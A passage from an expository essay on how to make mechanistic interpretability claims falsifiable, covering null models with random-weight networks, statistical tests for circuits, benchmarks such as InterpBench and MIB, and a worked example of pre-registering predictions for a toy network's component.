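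The other predictions rule out less. The theory predicts that "many" features should persist, which could mean 30 per cent or 70. It also requires a suitable limit on the number of active features, so a defender could blame a failed prediction on a badly chosen limit. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that autoencoders may instead agree because of regularities in the text. An embedding model with random weights would be a useful comparison for testing this. The theory also has to explain Paulo and Belrose's finding that many unshared features fire more often than the average shared one, since the most common atoms should be the easiest to find.

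However, failing to find atomic features doesn't show that there aren't any. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, almost all from the most common, as the atomic theory would predict. When all were equally common, one of those three designs recovered only three features while reproducing about 67 per cent of the variation. The fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. The features were present each time, but the standard measure of how well an autoencoder copies its input did not show which autoencoders had missed them.

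As of 2026, researchers can refute a feature's label as a claim about when the feature fires, and they often do. They don't yet know whether the features are the model's own. Lee and colleagues think many interpretations can't yet guide repairs, because the same intervention works on some inputs and fails on similar ones. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text. Narrowing its label to "refusals in chats" could be fair, since a model may have little reason to refuse anything elsewhere, and researchers could test the new label on new chats. Atomic features would need the same testing. Even if every autoencoder found the direction that makes the translation model choose the masculine form, researchers would still have to try a sentence about a female doctor to learn whether the direction represents doctors or men.

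## What must be fixed before an experiment so that a failed prediction counts?

Researchers can use a sentence about a female doctor to decide between two labels for a feature, but only if they have said beforehand which result would count against which label. Otherwise they can adjust their claim, their measure or the size of the effect they require after seeing the result. For instance, Makelov and colleagues' patch in GPT-2 greatly reduced the model's preference for the right name but rarely changed its answer. Someone who hadn't chosen a measure beforehand could call the patch a success by reporting the change in preference, or a failure by reporting the change in answers.

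Suppose a claim is false, but each way of testing it has a 5 per cent chance of seeming to support it. A researcher who can choose among four wordings of the claim and five measures has 20 ways to test it. If these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Tests on the same network usually overlap, so the real figure is lower, though rarely as low as 5 per cent. If she can also set the threshold after seeing the results, she can't fail. Anyone who reads only the successful version won't know that she swapped the claim.

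### From an intuition to a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that people who study neural networks relied too much on intuition and seldom stated a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. One example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had found that many methods drew nearly the same map after the network's weights were replaced with random ones. The maps also looked much like those drawn by a program that only traces edges. People notice edges too, so the maps seemed right whether or not they had anything to do with the network.

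Leavitt and Morcos then improved a vague hypothesis in steps, starting with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". Feature-selective neurons respond mainly to one feature, such as curves, and a DNN is a deep neural network. No result could contradict this hypothesis, because it doesn't define "foundation". A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but they could exist even if the network didn't depend on them. A third, better version predicts that ablating them lowers the network's accuracy.

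The strongest version of the explanation predicts that ablating a curve neuron lowers accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. A rival explanation is that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case removing a curve direction should do more damage than removing single neurons. This version is much easier to refute, but it gives no numbers, so a defender could still call a loose correlation "proportional".

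Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective neurons in the first place, because the network learned with them present. In separate experiments, Leavitt and Morcos penalised networks during training for having neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. The networks largely did as well without them, and some did better.

### Would a random network pass too?

Adebayo's random weights were an early null model. The test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ranks the trained network's score among those of the comparison networks. Here p is the share of all the networks, including the trained one, that score at least as high as the trained network. If the trained network is no different from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5 per cent, however few comparison networks the researcher uses. She repeats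 her whole method on each comparison network, so a method flexible enough to find a pattern anywhere will find it in those networks too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three trials of this test on probes, which are simple formulas trained to read a property from a model's activations. Each trial used 100 comparison networks. In BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still receives different numbers for "wonderful" and "terrible", and a probe can learn from those. The gap between the trained and random networks widened in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT had learned nothing about sentiment.

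Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. Here too, the other layers may well contain the information, since much of it comes from the words themselves.

The third trial tested whether a Pythia model with 160 million parameters represents where places are. The comparison networks kept the model's learned embeddings, the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer, but had random weights after that. Probes explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude from the embeddings alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers. Keeping the embeddings meant that the trial tested what the later layers add, rather than whether the model had learned any geography at all, which is a much easier test to pass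 and is what fully random networks would have tested.

The researcher therefore also has to choose the null model in advance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations, but this would be useless for many linear probes, because a probe can undo the rotation and get the same score. Rotation is a better comparison for a claim about individual units, because it mixes the units together.

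Comparison with a network that has random weights can rule out a score that comes entirely from the inputs, the network's design or the method's flexibility, but it can't rule out another mechanism that the trained network might have learned. A more demanding comparison uses a trained network in which the proposed mechanism is impossible, as Wu and colleagues did to test the evidence for cosets.

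### Testing six circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) propose five tests for circuits, three of which compare a circuit with an ideal one. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. In the independence test, once the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, every connection in the circuit should matter more than most irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues measure how much irrelevant connections matter by adding random paths to the circuit and removing connections from those paths.

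They tested two circuits that a tool called Tracr had compiled from short programs, and four that researchers had found in trained models, including the John and Mary circuit. Of the other three, the induction circuit completes repeated sequences, such as adding "ley" to "Durs" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The greater-than circuit completes a sentence about a war with an end year later than its start year, and the docstring circuit names the next variable in a description of code.

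| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | None (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| John and Mary | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but they report in an appendix that fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from irrelevant ones.

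A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show that it isn't ideal, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues allow a tolerance of 10 percentage points around one half in the equivalence test. By their formula, a circuit that beat the model on 2 of 10 inputs would pass, with a p-value of about 0.18, but one that beat it on 20 of 100 would clearly fail. The researcher therefore also has to fix the number of inputs before the experiment and work out how likely a test with that many inputs is to expose a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues say they did not study how often these two tests miss a real fault.

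Their other two tests compare a circuit with random ones. The John and Mary circuit and the greater-than circuit both matched the model better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the network did. These comparisons make a circuit's faithfulness score easier to interpret. Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 0.2 for the John and Mary circuit, but nobody could tell from that number alone whether it was good.

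The last test removes a circuit and compares the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from anywhere in the model. But when Shi and colleagues removed components by replacing their activations with those from an altered sentence, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit for the two GPT-2 tasks. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero. Someone free to choose the kind of ablation after the experiment could therefore choose the result. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests in this way.

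### Networks with a known mechanism

A researcher can check a method on a network whose mechanism she already knows. Tracr's networks are poor for this because most of their weights are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 small, more ordinary-looking networks to contain a chosen circuit.

The researchers first assign each step of the circuit to a part of the network. During training, they make the same interchange interventions on the circuit and the network, and penalise the network whenever its output differs from the circuit's. They also change activations outside the assigned parts and penalise any effect on the answer. Without this second penalty, the network could give perfect answers while relying partly on unassigned parts.

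Gupta and colleagues compared five methods of finding circuits, mainly on 16 of these networks. Automatic circuit discovery, which removes connections when doing so makes little difference, did clearly better than a method that searches for important components. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a change from the slope of the network's output instead of making the change, did poorly. It did much better with integrated gradients, a technique that adds up the slope over many small steps.

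The weakness of attribution patching, at least, also appears in an ordinary model. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, used attribution patching to predict the effect of ablating each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, and the predictions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. With integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.98.

A method that recovers the right circuit in InterpBench may not do so in GPT-2. InterpBench's networks are very small and do one task each. Their training also penalises any part that compensates for a change to the circuit, as GPT-2's backup heads do. So the benchmark leaves out the most troublesome case, in which several circuits can do the same job.

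*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part tests methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task, and the other tests methods for finding where a model holds a particular variable. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. The competition averaged scores over many circuit sizes, so entrants couldn't report only the size that scored best.

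When a language model's true mechanism is unknown, a high score shows that a circuit is faithful by the chosen measure, but rival circuits can both score well. The competition's results for variables require more caution. Entries that used non-linear methods improved substantially, but Sutter and colleagues had shown that non-linear maps can fit an algorithm to an untrained network. Running the winning entries on random networks would show how much of the improvement came from the maps.

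### Thresholds that could not fail

McCann set four numerical thresholds before analysing a network that had been trained to track nested brackets and had about 104,000 parameters. The explanation described what each part of the network does.

| What the explanation had to match | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output probabilities | Average gap (KL divergence) below 0.0001 | Missed by a factor of 1.74 |
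| Its weights | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| The effects of patching its parts | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| The effects of ablating its parts | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

McCann admits that only the first threshold was a real test. McCann had planned to write the explanation as a separate program, but instead derived it from the trained network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. McCann had also planned to predict the effects of patching by attribution patching. Across five versions of the network, three of the correlations were negative and the highest was 0.585. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which equal the measured effect apart from rounding. The thresholds did not change, but changing the explanation and the predictor guaranteed that three of them would be met.

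The thresholds were more useful when McCann compared separately trained copies of the network. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below 0.99, and McCann proposed that the copies do the same calculation in rotated coordinates. This swap came after a failure, but it had a further consequence that could be tested. After the right rotation, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy should work on another, and it worked almost as well there as on the copy it was trained on. But a rotation of Pythia-70m's 512-number activations has 130,816 adjustable quantities, so success on text that McCann hadn't used to fit the rotation would be the strongest evidence.

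In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) would rather have other researchers check such details. They propose a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that are too small for a paper. Under their draft guidelines, auditors would look for null models, tests on random or complete sets of examples, and failures as well as successes. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, so that people know what else to reconsider when one fails.

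The checklist is still a proposal, and its main example is the dispute about combined shuffles. It might not have settled that dispute, because Stander and colleagues' explanation had passed the several interventions they ran. Settling it required someone to think of a network in which cosets were impossible. Lan and colleagues themselves warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

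If several explanations pass, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. A researcher can narrow them to one by considering fewer candidates, but then she has to report her choice of candidates as an assumption. When there are too many explanations to list, like the 45,000 that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR, it would be more useful to report what they have in common. Prinz and colleagues did this when they found that one lobster synapse was weak in nearly every successful circuit.

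### Writing down one claim in advance

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend stating what a component is supposed to do and then choosing changes that would have different results under the rival accounts. In their example from neuroscience, a mouse waits to make a movement while neurons on both sides of its motor cortex stay active in a way that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, both might hold copies, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side seems able to sustain the activity and restore it in the other.

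Suppose a researcher wants to claim that the network in the lamp box adds the two digits and holds the total in component *c*. She found *c* using half of the 100 settings, and she keeps the other half for the test.

She starts with the rival accounts. Component *c* might hold only whether the first digit is odd, or only whether the second is, or the lamp might not depend on *c* at all. She plans interchange interventions on *c*. In a run on 3 and 4, she could replace *c*'s activation with its activation from a run on 5 and 1, where only the second digit's parity differs. She could also use a run on 2 and 6, where only the first digit's parity differs, or on 2 and 1, where both differ. The table shows what each account predicts for the lamp.

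| Digits that differ in being odd or even | *c* holds the total | *c* holds "first is odd" | *c* holds "second is odd" | *c* has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second only | switches | stays | switches | stays |
| First only | switches | switches | stays | stays |
| Both | stays | switches | switches | stays |

She will test 100 pairs of each kind. Her claim passes if the lamp switches for at least 90 pairs in each of the top two rows and for at most 10 in the bottom row. If *c* behaves as claimed on 95 per cent of all such pairs, she will still miss at least one of these thresholds by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

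She wants to distinguish adding from comparing, so random weights would be too weak a null model. Instead, she uses InterpBench's method to train a network that checks whether each digit is odd and then compares the results. Her whole procedure should find no total in this network, but the component that holds the result of the comparison passes all three rows, because replacing that result also makes the lamp follow the other setting. The null model shows that her list is missing a rival explanation, that *c* holds only whether the total is even.

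Interchanging *c* cannot separate these two accounts by its effect on the lamp, since the lamp depends only on whether the total is even. So she adds a prediction about *c* itself. If *c* holds the total, its activation should be the same for 3 and 4 as for 5 and 2, but different for 5 and 4. If it holds only whether the total is even, all three activations should be the same, and if it holds both digits, all three should differ. If *c* spaces the 19 possible totals evenly, 7 and 9 are a ninth of its range apart, so she will count activations within a twentieth of the range as equal. She requires the predicted pattern in at least 90 of 100 such comparisons. Even spacing is an auxiliary hypothesis, so before the test begins she checks it on the settings she used to find *c*.

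Then she writes down what each failure would cost her:

- If the lamp follows another column of the table, she gives up the claim that *c* holds the total.
- If it follows none of the columns, she gives up the rivals in the table as well.
- If the lamp follows her column but the activations for 7 and 9 are the same, she can say only that *c* holds whether the total is even, and she gives up the claim that *c* shows the network adding.
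- If the comparing network passes the revised test, her claim isn't refuted, but passing the test gives it no support.

After a failure, the researcher can look for the total in another component, but that is a new claim. If she lets herself try 40 components, she must also let her procedure try 40 in each comparison network. Lee and colleagues set similar requirements for using an explanation to repair a model: a stable component, predictable effects when someone changes it, and clear criteria for success and failure.

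### Exploration and missing rivals

A researcher has to explore the network before writing this protocol, because otherwise she would have no reason to choose *c*. Leavitt and Morcos still treat intuition as the place to start, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements. Stander and colleagues noticed the few distinct values in their hidden units before they had a mechanism to explain them. Exploring first does little harm if the later test uses inputs or networks that played no part in the exploration. The researcher can train another copy of a small network, but with a large language model she can usually only hold back some of the text, so she may mistake a peculiarity of that model for something more general.

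The threshold of 90 is also somewhat arbitrary, and *c* would still be interesting if the result were 88. She should report the 88 and say that the claim missed its threshold. If she hadn't set a threshold beforehand, she could have decided afterwards that 60 was enough.

The list of rivals is a harder problem, because it may be incomplete. The table gives some protection, because its three rows allow eight patterns of results, and the four that match no column would count against every account in the table. But she would not notice an unlisted rival that predicts the same pattern as her claim, as happened with the comparison before she ran the null model. A pass therefore supports her claim only against the rivals she tested. If she publishes the result of every intervention, and not just whether the claim passed, anyone who later thinks of another rival can check whether her data already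 rule it out.
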